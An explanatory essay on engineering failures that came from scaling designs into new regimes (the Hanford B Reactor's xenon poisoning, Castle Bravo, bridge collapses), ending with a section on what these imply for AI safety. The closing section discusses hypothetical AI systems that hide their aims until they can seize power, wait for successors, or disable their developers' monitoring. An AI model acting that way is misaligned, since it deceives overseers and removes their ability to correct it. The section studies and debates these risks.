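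| X-10 at 1,000 kilowatts | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.7 | 0.03% |
| B Reactor at 250,000 kilowatts | 4 × 10¹² | 21 | 0.9% |

A loss of 0.03% is easy to overlook, but a loss of 0.9% uses up almost half of the B Reactor's surplus, which Babcock puts at 2% and which the reactor also needed for other things.

Xenon caused trouble in the B Reactor because of the reactor's high neutron flux, not its total power alone. The B Reactor produced 250 times the power of X-10 from about six times as much uranium, so its flux was about 45 times as high. A reactor with 250 times as much uranium as X-10, run at X-10's flux, would also have produced 250 megawatts, but it would have lost no larger a share of its neutrons to xenon than X-10 did.

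### The traces at Oak Ridge

X-10 had shown the effect, but its operators had not recognised it. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge Graphite Reactor*, put the loss at about 0.025% when the reactor ran at 500 kilowatts. This is slightly more than the table gives, probably because the table uses an average flux and the flux was higher in the middle of the reactor, where an absorber has the most effect. To make up for the loss, operators had to move the control rods about 15 inches over 20 hours.

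Xenon's effect at X-10 was large enough to notice, but the reactor also lost reactivity as it warmed up, so its operators routinely pulled the control rods out after every start. After the shutdown at Hanford, Lyle Borst and others at Oak Ridge looked for xenon's effect and saw it very clearly.

Babcock and Wheeler had gone to Oak Ridge to look for such an effect before the B Reactor started. Wheeler's job was to think of what could go wrong, and one possibility was that fission might produce a *poison*, a substance that absorbs too many neutrons. He had calculated that no single fission product would matter much if its absorption cross-section stayed below about 150,000 barns. That was three times the largest then known, so a dangerous poison seemed unlikely, but the possibility still worried him.

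They needed to know how X-10's reactivity changed when it started up and shut down. The operators had not calibrated their equipment well enough to tell them, and Babcock thought they were embarrassed about it. He had the authority to insist, but he needed their goodwill and let the matter drop. More than forty years later he still didn't know if he had been right. Leona Marshall, a physicist at Hanford, recalls in *The Control Room* that X-10 "showed signs of misbehavior" that might have come from a poison, but that nobody could prove it.

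With a good measurement of xenon's effect at Oak Ridge, the designers could have estimated the loss in the B Reactor, whose flux was about 80 times that of X-10 at 500 kilowatts. Scaling up a 0.025% loss in proportion gives 2%, the B Reactor's whole surplus. This overstates the danger, because xenon's effect levels off at high flux, but the designers would have known to leave room for more fuel.

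Snell and Weinberg think it was "probably for the better" that nobody knew about the loss of neutrons to xenon, since the project could hardly have tolerated another loss of half a percent or so when X-10 was being designed. They may be right, because the Chicago physicists at first preferred to cool the Hanford reactors with helium. Water would absorb too many neutrons, and a known loss to xenon would have made it look even worse.

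In the museum's *Dale Babcock’s and Samuel McNeight’s Interview (1965)*, Babcock gives another reason why X-10 was a poor guide to Hanford. He says that cooling Hanford was "a completely new venture" because the B Reactor used water, whereas X-10 used air. But xenon forms in the fuel whatever the coolant is, so X-10 was a fairly good pilot plant for the problem that stopped the B Reactor, even though it was a bad one for cooling, which everyone was thinking about.

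### More fuel, and why there was room for it

The solution was to load fuel into more of the reactor's channels. Hilberry recalls that 900 or 1,000 loaded channels had been enough to start the chain reaction. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, gives the calculated minimum as about 1,500 and says that the power finally held steady with about 1,950 of the 2,004 channels in use. According to Babcock, the reactor first reached about 200 megawatts, then rose to 250 as the neutrons gradually destroyed other absorbers inside it. Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning* reports that operators removed the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944 and that plutonium reached the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos on 2 February 1945.

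The extra fuel supplied enough reactivity for the reactor to run at high power despite the xenon. The Department of Energy writes that scientists solved the problem by raising the power enough to "overwhelm the xenon", which is misleading because more power makes more xenon.

Bankoff thinks that without enough spare channels the reactor would have been useless. Babcock guesses that it would have managed about 100 megawatts, and he would only argue with an estimate below 50. Hilberry also thought it would have run, though perhaps so slowly that producing the plutonium would have taken ten or even a hundred times as long. The equation supports Babcock and Hilberry's view that the reactor would have run. Since fission produces the xenon, a reactor with little reactivity to spare can settle at a lower power, where there is less xenon to overcome. With a surplus of 0.3%, for example, a fully loaded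 B Reactor could have run at roughly 65 megawatts.

The B Reactor shut down completely because the xenon took hours to build up. By then the operators had raised the power higher than the loaded fuel could sustain, and iodine in the fuel kept decaying into xenon as the power fell.

The people involved disagree about why the reactor had so many spare channels. In Babcock's account, which is the most detailed, the design had been losing reactivity through small changes, such as extra holes for instruments, larger safety rods and slightly more aluminium in the tubes. He and Wheeler had raised the problem at weekly meetings and been told that it could wait. When the blocks for the reactor's shield were almost ready to leave the factory, he and George Graves, DuPont's assistant technical director, met two manufacturing managers on a Saturday afternoon and asked for wider holes in the blocks and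 2,004 channels instead of 1,500. The change took about a week, and Babcock was unpopular with the manufacturing division for some time afterwards.

In the museum's *George Graves's Interview*, Graves says there is "some mythology" about the tubes. He remembers that he and Crawford Greenewalt, the technical director, agreed early on to keep a 10% safety factor and kept it when the Chicago physicists ordered a late design change. His 10% is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because 2,004 channels are about a third more than 1,500.

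Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work, with ordering one-third more capacity than the calculations required, and says he did so because it was normal practice among chemical engineers. Walter Simon, Hanford's first operations manager, describes adding such margins as a company habit in the museum's *Walter Simon's Interview*. He says that if someone asked DuPont for a two-storey building, its designers put in enough steel for four.

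Wheeler thought there was a more specific reason. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, he says Graves added 400 tubes after questioning him about fission products that might stop the reaction. Hilberry and the museum's profile of Graves also trace the decision to Wheeler's worries. Roger Rohrbacher, who worked at Hanford, tells a story, which he presents as hearsay, in which Greenewalt asks General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who would be blamed if the plant failed, and Groves asks how many more tubes he wants.

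These accounts are memories, most of them recorded decades later, but they are more consistent than they first appear. DuPont liked to build in a margin, and Wheeler kept giving its engineers reasons for one. In the museum's *John Wheeler’s Interview (1986)*, he says that Graves's questions were partly what first made him think about poisons. Babcock, who was at the meeting where the change was proposed, recalls that the argument was mainly about the small losses that everyone could already see.

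No version describes anyone choosing the number of channels by calculating the effect of a poison like xenon. Hilberry says the margin turned out to be "just adequate". DuPont deserves credit for having a margin, but was lucky that it was big enough.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual explosion was about 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction, and remains the largest the country has set off.

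The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would be practically inert, but it greatly increased the yield. An earlier full-scale test in 1952 had used a fuel without lithium, so its success gave no evidence about how lithium-7 would behave.

Fallout fell on inhabited atolls to the east, including Rongelap, where many people developed radiation sickness and burns. American ships did not evacuate the islanders until two days later. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. The harm resulted partly from the unexpected yield and partly from the organisers' decision to go ahead despite forecasts that the wind was becoming less favourable.

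The designers' calculations for Hanford and Bikini each left out a reaction of a particular nucleus. But the problem at the B Reactor was self-limiting, because xenon absorbed more neutrons as the flux rose and brought the power back down. The engineers had days to find the cause, and the reactor was still intact and had room for more fuel.

At Bikini the missing process added energy to the explosion, which was over before anyone could respond. Only distance could protect people, and the organisers had to set that distance beforehand, using a yield estimate that was too low. They made the danger zone much larger for later tests. The second reaction at T2 was *self-amplifying* in the strict sense, because its heat sped it up.

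The same process can limit a system at one time and amplify its behaviour at another. *Xenon Poisoning*, a university teaching page from HyperPhysics, discusses xenon in connection with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. On the night of the accident, xenon held the reactor's power down, and the operators pulled out most of the control rods to compensate. When the power began to climb, neutrons destroyed xenon faster than decaying iodine could replace it, which pushed the power up further. Xenon makes a rise in power steeper for the first few minutes and limits it only after several hours, when new iodine has had time to decay. Other features of the design, especially the way the reaction sped up when the cooling water boiled, contributed more to the explosion.

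## What the failures have in common, and how common they are

Xenon was already absorbing neutrons in the small reactor at Oak Ridge, but it became a serious problem only at Hanford. In 1977 Paul Sibly and his doctoral adviser, Alastair Walker, argued that large bridges had repeatedly failed in much the same way. Brady reports that they examined 143 accidents, but their argument rests on a handful of famous ones: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the steel box-girder bridges that collapsed around 1970.

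Sibly and Walker argue that some factor has only a secondary effect on strength or stability in early examples of a structural form, but becomes the most important one as engineers build larger examples. The designers in these cases had provided all the strength that the accepted method required. The bridges collapsed because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Sibly and Walker added that, after years of success, engineers forgot what the method was based on and where it stopped being valid.

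### The Dee, the Tay, Quebec and the box girders

Robert Stephenson's bridge over the River Dee carried a railway on cast-iron girders. Foundries rarely cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so builders joined them end to end for longer spans and added wrought-iron ties for safety (Petroski, American Scientist, 2004). The Dee Bridge spanned almost 100 feet, the longest of its type. It collapsed in 1847, just after workers added a load of gravel to the roadbed.

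The secondary factor was sideways buckling, in which a beam loaded from above twists and bows out to one side. In the simplest theory of a narrow beam, tripling the length cuts the breaking load to a third and the sideways buckling load to a ninth, so beyond some length a beam buckles before it breaks. According to Brady, the ties made matters worse by squeezing and bending the beams they were supposed to help.

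The Dee bridge fits the thesis well, although not everyone had missed the danger. The government's inspector disliked this kind of trussing, but virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge in 1846 because so many similar ones seemed to be working.

The factor at the Tay Bridge in Scotland was wind. In December 1879 a storm blew the highest girders into the river along with a train carrying 75 passengers. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force the bridge might have met that night.

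The Tay Bridge is the weakest of the five cases. It was the longest bridge in the world from end to end, but Petroski points out that none of its spans was longer than those engineers had already built. Wind was also a familiar load, but Bouch used far too low a figure for it. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", and a later study of photographs of the wreckage supports him. It found many broken lugs where the bracing had been fastened, which suggests that passing trains had rocked the loose structure until the metal cracked from fatigue.

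The Quebec Bridge, a cantilever bridge, collapsed during construction in 1907 when members under compression buckled, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. Buckling becomes more of a danger as a bridge grows, because a larger bridge has more of its own weight to carry. A royal commission found that the engineers had not taken the size of the structure seriously enough.

Scale was only partly to blame for the Quebec Bridge collapse. The main span, at 1,800 feet, was less than 6% longer than that of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, and engineers had known how columns buckle since the eighteenth century. A miscalculation and poor supervision also contributed. Brady, in *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, reports that the steel was 10% heavier than the designers had calculated, which raised the stresses by 7%, and that this was discovered early in construction. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer in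 charge, never visited the site.

A steel box girder is a long hollow box welded together from thin plates. Firth's *Learning from history* lists three box girder bridges that collapsed: one at Milford Haven in Wales in 1970, which killed four people; the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne a few months later, which killed 35; and one near Koblenz in Germany in 1971, which killed 12. The factor in these collapses was small imperfections in the plates. No plate is perfectly flat, and welding leaves stresses locked in the steel, so a real plate buckles at a lower load than an ideal one. This difference hardly matters in a thick plate but can be decisive in a thin one.

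The physics of the box-girder failures fits Sibly and Walker's thesis about as well as the Dee bridge failure does, but their claim about forgetting doesn't fit. Box girders had developed rapidly in the 1960s, so many of the engineers who had worked out the design methods were presumably still practising. The British inquiry under Alec Merrison wrote new design rules, but it also asked for independent checks of the design and the contractor's building method, clear responsibilities, and qualified supervisors on site, all of which guard against ordinary mistakes.

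### The thirty-year cycle

The failures happened 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker mentioned the regular spacing only as a point for discussion and suggested it might reflect a "communication gap" between one generation of engineers and the next.

Petroski went further, arguing that success makes a design's safety features look superfluous, and that designers remove them once the people who knew their purpose have gone. This happened to John Roebling's diagonal stays. The Happy Pontist's *Learning from bridge failure* (2008), a post on a bridge engineer's blog, reports a speaker named Jolyon Gill's point that if fewer bridges fail, engineers learn less and become less able to prevent the next failure.

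In the early 1990s Petroski speculated that a dramatic failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, where straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. Engineers were quickly increasing the spans of these bridges, and the cables had begun to vibrate in unexpected ways, especially in the rain. On the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, they swung from side to side by as much as 4 feet. But by 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed.

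Instead, two footbridges swayed sideways under pedestrians. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, although it had passed a test with 150 people dancing on it. London's Millennium Bridge closed after three days in June 2000. Petroski argued in American Scientist that the two bridges fulfilled the prediction.

The swaying is good evidence for Sibly and Walker's thesis about behaviour. The sideways push of a footstep had caused no trouble on earlier footbridges, but it dominated the response of these longer, lighter ones. Protesters had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway sideways in 1975, and a crowd did the same to the Golden Gate Bridge at its fiftieth anniversary in 1987. Footbridge designers generally regarded these warnings as anomalies.

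The footbridges are a poor test of the forecast, though, because Petroski had named a different type of bridge and expected a dramatic failure. Neither footbridge fell, and the London one reopened in 2002 after engineers modified it. If a closure counts as a failure, many more bridges could be said to fit the forecast.

The forecast date was also flexible. Soon after the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range", though he admitted he hadn't studied the bridge in detail. According to Brady, Petroski now excludes the collapse because it was caused by undersized gusset plates (which join a bridge's beams together) and not by a new type of behaviour. A window of seven years on either side of the forecast date covers 15 years out of every 30, so a failure at a random time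 would have an even chance of falling inside it.

The cycle also depends on which failures were chosen for the list. Wind and other oscillating forces destroyed or severely damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, some of them in much the same way as Tacoma Narrows. Those that collapsed belong on the list as much as the Tay Bridge does, and adding them would break up the regular spacing.

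After Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* (2013) appeared in The Structural Engineer, Alan Hayward, the founding engineer of the consultancy Cass Hayward, questioned whether the cycle was valid. The magazine printed his objection with Brady's reply as Hayward and Brady's *Comment and Reply* (2013). In his article for Engineers Ireland, Brady accepts that the interval may well be a coincidence, which seems right, since five dates can't establish a cycle. He argues that the failures reveal the danger of complacency either way. If the cycle holds, the next failure is due around 2030, and Petroski's favoured candidate is again the cable-stayed bridge.

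### The missing denominator

Sibly's doctoral thesis was mainly about failures caused by extending existing methods to new situations, so his cases show that large steps can fail, but not how often they do. Estimating the failure rate would require a count of all the large steps engineers have taken, including the ones that worked. Surveys of structural failures can't provide that count, because they also start from failures.

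Some very large steps did work. The Forth Bridge, with spans of about 1,700 feet, used a type of structure that was still relatively unfamiliar, and it was an immediate success. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 nearly doubled the record for the longest suspension span. Cable-stayed bridges have reached lengths their early developers never imagined, and when the cables shook, engineers fitted dampers.

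The Quebec Bridge collapsed after a much smaller increase in span than any of these, so the size of an increase is a poor guide to its danger. Petroski's explanation, in Discover, was that engineers take great care over a daring design, whereas a standard one can seem to need only routine calculation, and less experienced people do the detailed work. The Forth Bridge supports this explanation, since its engineers designed it just after the Tay disaster, when they had good reason to be cautious, and made it massive partly to restore public confidence.

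The successes need the same scrutiny as the failures, because some of them were lucky. Petroski says that if the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg, people would have praised its design and built bigger liners. The Golden Gate Bridge may be an actual case of a lucky success, since a model section of its deck later proved unstable in a wind tunnel. Petroski also worries that dampers have made engineers overconfident about cable-stayed bridges by stopping vibration that no one fully understands.

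What the surveys can show is what share of failures involve something new, and the share is small. GlobalSpec, an engineering website, summarises a study by the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology of 800 structural failures in which 504 people died. This is apparently the study published as Matousek and Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976). Where engineers were at fault, the causes were:

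| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Insufficient knowledge | 36% |
| Underestimation of influence | 16% |
| Ignorance, carelessness or negligence | 14% |
| Forgetfulness or error | 13% |
| Relying on others without enough control | 9% |
| Objectively unknown situation | 7% |
| Everything else | 5% |

Only 7% of these failures came from something that nobody knew. "Insufficient knowledge" is a separate category, so it presumably covers failures where other people had the knowledge. "Underestimation of influence" is probably the closest match to Sibly and Walker's secondary factor, and including it would raise the 7% to 23%.

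*A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) found no new type of failure in 32 cases. Contractors caused about 60% of the failures and designers about 40%. But Duckenfield chose the cases partly for the lessons they offered. He also notes that Irish structures tend to be smaller and less innovative than those elsewhere, so one would expect few failed extrapolations among them.

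Duckenfield also reproduces a much older tally by the Swiss engineer Edouard Elskes, who listed 42 iron bridges that collapsed between 1852 and 1893. Eight had bad foundations, four suffered an impact or something similar, ten fell during construction or dismantling, and nine failed during load tests. The other 11 were too weak, and Elskes could recognise no other cause. If new behaviour caused any of the collapses, they were probably among those 11, which make up about a quarter of the total.

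A book by the German engineer Joachim Scheer covers at least 440 failed bridges. The Happy Pontist, who reviewed it, thinks floods are probably the biggest cause of bridge collapse in history, although the book includes few flood failures. Scheer found hardly any recent failure that more detailed calculation could have prevented. In his view, the engineers had either been reckless or never considered that the structure could fail the way it did. The second explanation is close to what Sibly and Walker had in mind.

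Other studies mainly blame human error. Blockley's *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977) examined 23 major accidents and found that human error of some kind was the dominant reason. Ren's *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (2024) cites a wide range of studies that reach the same conclusion, and the Ship Structure Committee's *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability* (1994) says much the same about ships and offshore platforms.

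These findings conflict with Sibly and Walker's less than they seem to, because failing to notice that a design has entered a new regime is also a human error. A surveyor could reasonably classify Tacoma Narrows under insufficient knowledge, underestimation or an unknown situation. The surveys do show that a structural failure picked at random probably involved a bad weld, a missed check or an overloaded prop.

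New behaviour may still account for a larger share of deaths than of failures, because extending a design to record size puts more people and money at risk in one structure. The Quebec collapse killed 75 people, while the 800 failures in the Swiss study killed 504 in total. This comparison is unfair, however, because Quebec is on the list partly for being a catastrophe.

### Who already knew

The table compares nine cases. It leaves out the Tay, which did not extend the form in any way that clearly mattered.

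| Case | Control parameter | Tested range | New effect | Known beforehand? | Warnings | Survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee Bridge, 1847 | Girder length | Shorter girders of the same type | Sideways buckling | No theory yet | The inspector's doubts | No |
| Quebec Bridge, 1907 | Span and weight | Cantilevers up to about 1,700 feet | Buckling under its own weight | Yes | Steel 10% too heavy | No |
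| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Deck slenderness, wind speed | Wider or heavier decks | Flutter | Yes, from older bridges and aircraft | Months of waves, twisting models | The bridge fell, but nobody died |
| P-38, 1941 | Mach number | Slower flight, wings tested alone | Changed airflow at the tail | Only in parts | Gilkey's dive | Sometimes |
| B Reactor, 1944 | Neutron flux | A reactor with about 1/45 of the flux | Xenon absorbing neutrons | The isotope, but not how strongly it absorbs | Odd behaviour at Oak Ridge | Yes |
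| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Lithium-7 in the fuel | A test without lithium | Lithium-7 adding to the yield | Designers assumed it was inert | None reported | No |
| Box girders, 1970–71 | Thinness of plates | Earlier box girders | Buckling from small imperfections | Largely | Milford Haven, before West Gate | No |
| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Span, slenderness, size of crowd | Shorter, stiffer footbridges | Sideways push of walkers | Yes, from road bridges | Solferino, the year before | Yes |
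| T2 Laboratories, 2007 | Vessel size, temperature | One litre, up to 380°F | Trapped heat, then a second reaction | Yes, by a competitor | Early batches that overheated | No |

Few of these failures were caused by physics unknown to science. The closest cases are Castle Bravo and the reactor failure caused by xenon, whose strength of absorption nobody had measured. The Dee bridge partly fits, because engineers had no theory of sideways buckling until 1899. The P-38 is harder to classify, because the separate facts had all been published but nobody had put them together.

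In the other five, someone already had most of the relevant knowledge, though not always the designer. T2's only American competitor understood the reaction that destroyed T2's plant. The footbridge designers could have learned from what crowds had done to two road bridges. The Happy Pontist describes the effect at Tacoma as perhaps "forgotten rather than an unknown". The dye maker Morton ignored recommendations from its own research unit. More basic research would have helped with xenon and lithium-7. In most of the other cases, it would have helped more to talk to people outside the project or listen to those who were already worried.

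Warnings were common as well, and only Castle Bravo seems to have had none. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Learning from failure* includes indifference to warning signs among the factors that recur in major failures. But a warning alone didn't make a failure survivable. At Quebec and T2, the people in charge carried on despite warnings. The B Reactor and the Millennium Bridge survived because the trouble developed slowly enough for people to shut them, and because both could be modified afterwards.

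All this looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Investigators searched for earlier knowledge of flutter or xenon because they already knew that these effects had caused the failures. Designers had to pick out the important effect from many others that might have mattered but didn't. Even after the B Reactor had shut down, people at Hanford suspected several other causes before xenon. Many warnings also come to nothing, or seem to, as the Golden Gate Bridge's undulations did.

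## The argument from engineering failures to AI safety

Most of the designers in these cases trusted a method because it had worked on earlier versions. AI developers do much the same whenever they replace one model generation with the next, and several writers think they should expect similar surprises. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers check their safety methods on the models they already have.
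2. A more capable model may enter conditions that those checks did not cover, where different effects decide how it behaves.
3. Some failures in those conditions will come without warning, or nobody will be able to undo them.
4. So a method's success on earlier models is weak evidence that developers can rely on it in later ones.

An invented example shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose a method fails 1% of the time under familiar conditions and 50% of the time under new ones, and the next model has a one-in-ten chance of entering new conditions. The overall chance of failure is

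0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

If further testing on existing models cut the 1% to zero, the total would still be 5%. But if the chance of entering new conditions were one in a hundred, the total would be only about 1.5%. The third premise affects how much a 5% risk matters, though not the calculation itself. People can live with a fairly high failure rate when they notice failures and can repair them.

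### What the engineering cases support

The first premise describes how AI developers work, so evidence from bridges and reactors can't confirm it. The engineering cases do add a complication, because several of the designers, including those at T2 and Lockheed, had not run tests that were possible at the time. These failures are a reason to test more, but they don't show that a thorough test would have missed the problem.

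The cases show that the second premise can come true, but not how often, since nobody has counted the large steps that worked.

The record on the third premise is mixed. T2's second reaction stayed hidden and nobody could stop Castle Bravo, but most of the failures came with warnings. None was irreversible in the sense that the most worried writers on AI have in mind. People died, but other engineers investigated and built again. The claim that one failure could end everybody's chance to try again needs separate evidence about AI.

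### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are concerned with *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* calls aligning it "a cursed problem". In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak quotes their view that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after."

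"Before" is the period when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after" is when they could do both. People can survive a failed test only in the first period, but alignment has to hold in the second. An AI with its own aims has little reason to rebel while it would lose. The weakness that makes a test safe therefore also makes it unrepresentative, so more careful testing doesn't solve this problem.

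Yudkowsky defends the idea at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion. The temptation is greater with the larger sum, even if the person stays the same.

His best engineering example is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 and lost 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but nobody could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

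Yudkowsky also uses the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. German forces came through the lightly defended Ardennes forest in 1940, and France had no chance to rebuild the line and try again, which makes this a good example of a contest with one attempt. But he mentions that the French had ignored war games suggesting such an attack might work, so it is a poor example of an unforeseeable danger.

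John Wentworth begins *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) by granting that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most fields. He thinks people will probably survive if this also works for AI alignment, so he argues that researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail.

One of these is that people may hide problems while trying to remove them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, but the programs keep failing. He thinks *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard method that trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour, has the same weakness, because it rewards whatever looks good to the people judging.

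Tests can also miss a danger because nobody thinks to ask about it. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Tests of its power output would not reveal that risk. The designers of the Millennium Bridge similarly failed to ask about the sideways force of footsteps.

Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Only a large test lasting decades would have revealed its harm to people, and the public ended up being the test subjects. The essay explains how iteration can fail, but not how likely it is to fail. It is mainly advice about where to direct effort.

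In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026) treats the lithium-7 reaction at Castle Bravo as an example of dangers "latent in nature" that able scientists overlook. But he mostly worries that a superintelligence would speed up the discovery of destructive technologies, which could happen even if the AI did exactly what its users asked. His use of the case therefore gives little support to the claim that alignment methods will stop working from one model generation to the next.

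Steam engines are another common comparison. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle that reportedly had no brakes and ran into a wall. A pump stands still, so seventy years of experience with pumps would not have taught anyone to fit brakes. Cugnot could add brakes afterwards, and people use the comparison to make readers ask what would have happened if he couldn't.

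These writers are in the minority even among people who worry about AI. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) attributes the view that "we only have one shot" to Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth, and says that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies don't share it.

### Would problems appear first in a mild form?

Barak objects that Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence. If capability grows gradually, there are many stages between an AI that leaks private data and one that could kill everyone. Developers would see failures grow larger and learn which of their methods keep working. An AI that still makes mistakes at other tasks should also make mistakes when hiding its intentions. Sam Marks, quoted in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, expects deceptive behaviour to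 appear before AI systems are good at deceiving people, which would give researchers some chances to correct it.

Yudkowsky replies that a gradual process can still move too fast for people to respond. The German army crossed the French border one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the second. A smooth change can also push a system past a threshold, as a slowly rising wind does to a bridge deck.

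Deception poses a more specific difficulty. Suppose every AI above some capability level *X* can reliably hide its aims, and AI systems can seize power only above a much higher level *Y*. Researchers can then catch and study deceptive models only below *X*, but their methods have to work up to *Y*. Even just below *X*, a method that seems to have eliminated deception may only have taught the model to hide it better.

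This scenario requires models to wait. A model between *X* and *Y* can't seize power itself, and its developers will soon replace it. It has a reason to stay hidden only if a later model's success would serve its aims, for example because the two share the same goals. Otherwise, it might try to seize power despite poor odds before it is replaced, and the attempt would warn people. Researchers can look for signs that current models would help their successors, although the models best at hiding this would be the hardest to study.

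A warning is also useful only if the developer fixes the underlying fault. A developer whose business depends on a faulty model may reduce the visible problem just enough to keep using it, leaving the faults that are hardest to see. T2's operators did something similar by cooling the early batches that overheated and then continuing production.

Continuity is a good reason to expect warnings of failures that don't depend on the AI waiting for an opportunity, such as misreading instructions or exploiting a flaw in how its training scores it. It is a weaker reason to expect warnings of failures in which an AI conceals its aims to gain power. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post identifies the likelihood of this second kind of failure as the crux of the dispute, which seems right.

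Some optimists also argue from the fact that no sudden break between capability and alignment has occurred so far. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate about such a break, disputes this inference. It argues that the danger comes from combining the generation of ideas, selection among them and unlimited accumulation of the results, and that the public models of its time did not have this combination to any significant degree. If so, their good behaviour is as little evidence about later models as T2's routine batches were about the second reaction. But this argument is only as convincing as the theory behind it, and each generation of models that acquires more of the combination without a break is evidence against that theory.

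### Can one more training run break a method?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable develops independent goals while working on difficult mathematics problems for 16 hours on 200,000 processors. The run is large, but small compared with all the training that came before it. A safety method that worked before the run seems unlikely to fail completely after it. If more training made the model worse, it would probably make it only somewhat worse, and developers would notice.

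Developers can also scale up in smaller steps. A developer planning to increase training computation 10,000-fold could first do a run with a 100-fold increase and examine the result. The trial would cost about 1% as much as the full run, so there is little financial reason to skip it.

The engineering cases are a reason not to judge a step's risk by its size alone, since the Quebec Bridge and Synthron's last batch were both only modestly larger than what had worked before. A small addition to an AI's training might likewise matter a great deal if it supplied the last part of some ability. A developer can also put a model in new conditions without any further training, by giving it access to the internet or to company accounts.

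These examples don't refute the case for small steps, because neither Quebec's engineers nor Synthron's managers stopped to test what had changed. A developer who pauses after each step to look for new behaviour is better placed than they were.

However, small risks add up. Some optimists hope that each generation of AI will help to align a slightly more capable successor. If each handover works 98% of the time, independently of the others, twenty handovers will all succeed only about 67% of the time. The steps may also get larger, since the same percentage improvement is a bigger absolute change in a more capable model. But developers may learn from each handover how to do the next one better, which would lower the risk per step.

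### Why recovery was possible

Engineers recovered from nearly all the failures described so far, and suspension bridges, fast aircraft and chemical plants became safer partly because of those failures. Judging by this record, a new regime usually causes harm that engineers can recover and learn from, and one could expect the same of AI.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies this attitude to AI. It compares early, broadly capable systems to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers keep a bad throw out of the gutter. It proposes that developers make it a top priority to build safeguards for noticing a misaligned model and correcting course, even if they can't solve alignment itself.

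The best rejoinder is that engineers could learn from these failures because there was always someone outside them with the time and means to study them. The Quebec collapse killed workers, but the profession recovered. Wentworth argues that organisations constantly hide serious problems, and that humanity has survived this only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century abilities. The historical record is also bound to look reassuring on this point, because a failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

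Systems for recovering from failures can also fail. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which could receive software updates by radio so that engineers could fix problems from Earth. In November 1982, an update intended to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander never received another update. An AI that interfered with its developers' monitoring would similarly disable their means of correcting it, and it might do so on purpose.

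But the lander had already worked on Mars for six years by then. The landing allowed only one attempt, and it succeeded even though engineers could not reach the lander to repair it. Yudkowsky's examples are all drawn from failures, so, like the famous bridge collapses, they don't show what fraction of such projects fail.

Another commenter under his post points out that an AI trying to seize power would also have to make its first attempt without having tested it. This might well help people, but one failed attempt would not necessarily prevent the next, and people would have to stop every one.

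### What people can learn before the critical attempt

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments beforehand. He accused Yudkowsky of confusing the two claims.

Yudkowsky denies that he ever meant the second. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which popularised the phrase "first critical try", allows that people can gather information from weaker systems. Mars Observer illustrates his position. Earlier probes taught NASA a great deal, and without them the mission would have failed sooner, but NASA still had not learned enough.

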